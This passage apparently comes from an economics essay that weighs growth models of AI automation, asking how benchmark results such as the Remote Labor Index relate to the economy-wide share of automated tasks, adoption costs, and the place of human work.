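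Because the model has a single stock of ideas, it also leaves out AI that improves itself. An advance in AI affects later AI research no more than an advance in any other field does. Coey suggests separate stocks for different kinds of ideas. Another suggestion is to add "digital workers" that do tasks alongside people and machines. In a task model, however, software that can do a person's task already counts as capital, and the effect of digital workers would depend on how many tasks they could do and how cheaply.

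A further objection is that Jones and Tonetti assume a better computer improves only the computer's own tasks, which leaves out tasks that people and AI do together. The assumption works if tasks are narrow enough, because a doctor's work then separates into steps for the doctor and steps for the machine. But the language model's lists include tasks as broad as managing a factory, where AI may well make a manager faster without replacing them. Human productivity would then grow by more than 0.5% a year, and the economy would grow faster even if people kept some tasks forever.

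### Why AI's abilities are not the same as β

Recent progress on one test has been far faster than either simulation assumes. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

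In 13 months, the share of projects that the best agent could not complete fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, a relative drop of 40%. The same drop would take 30 years if people lost 1.7% of their remaining tasks a year, as in private business since 1950, and 12 years at the computer industry's rate of 4.2%.

But the index measures what AI can do, whereas β measures what machines actually do across the whole economy. A task counts towards β only once firms have automated it, and they do so only if the machine is cheaper after they have paid for checking and correcting its work. If an agent succeeds on 41% of projects and a client can't easily tell which ones, the client may still prefer to hire a person. On the other hand, each project consists of several tasks, and an agent that fails at a project may still do most of its tasks well. The share of tasks AI could take over in this kind of work may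 therefore be higher than 41%.

Setting up an AI system for a task also has a fixed cost, which small firms may never recover. If training a system to spot faulty parts costs $200,000 and saves $2 per inspection, it pays off only after 100,000 inspections. *AI and Scale* (2026) estimates such costs for computer vision and finds that scale explains about 63% of the differences between tasks in AI's advantage over people. It projects that only 23% of US firms will have adopted computer vision by 2035, but that these firms will employ 60% of workers. The share of firms that adopt AI and the share weighted by employment can therefore suggest very different values of β.

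Jobs also include tasks that a test of one skill doesn't measure. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more radiologists today, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the many things they do besides reading scans. He contrasts them with Uber drivers, whose wages would fall because AI could take over the whole job. Sometimes people also prefer that a person do the task. Jones points out that a phone can beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet chess played by people has never been more popular.

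Much of economists' disagreement seems to be about this step from what AI can do to how it is used. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

The index also covers only work that people can do remotely. Even if firms used infinitely productive AI for all such work tomorrow, the gain under the formula above would be 19% at σ = 0.3, or 48% if the displaced workers moved to other tasks. Growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over physical work too, so progress in robotics is probably a better guide than further gains on the index to whether McCluskey or Jones is right.

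AI could cause harm before β rises. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI, because nearly all of them have to improve first, but can make the dangers arrive sooner, because breaking a single link is enough. Someone could use an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, and do great damage while people were still doing most of the work they do now.
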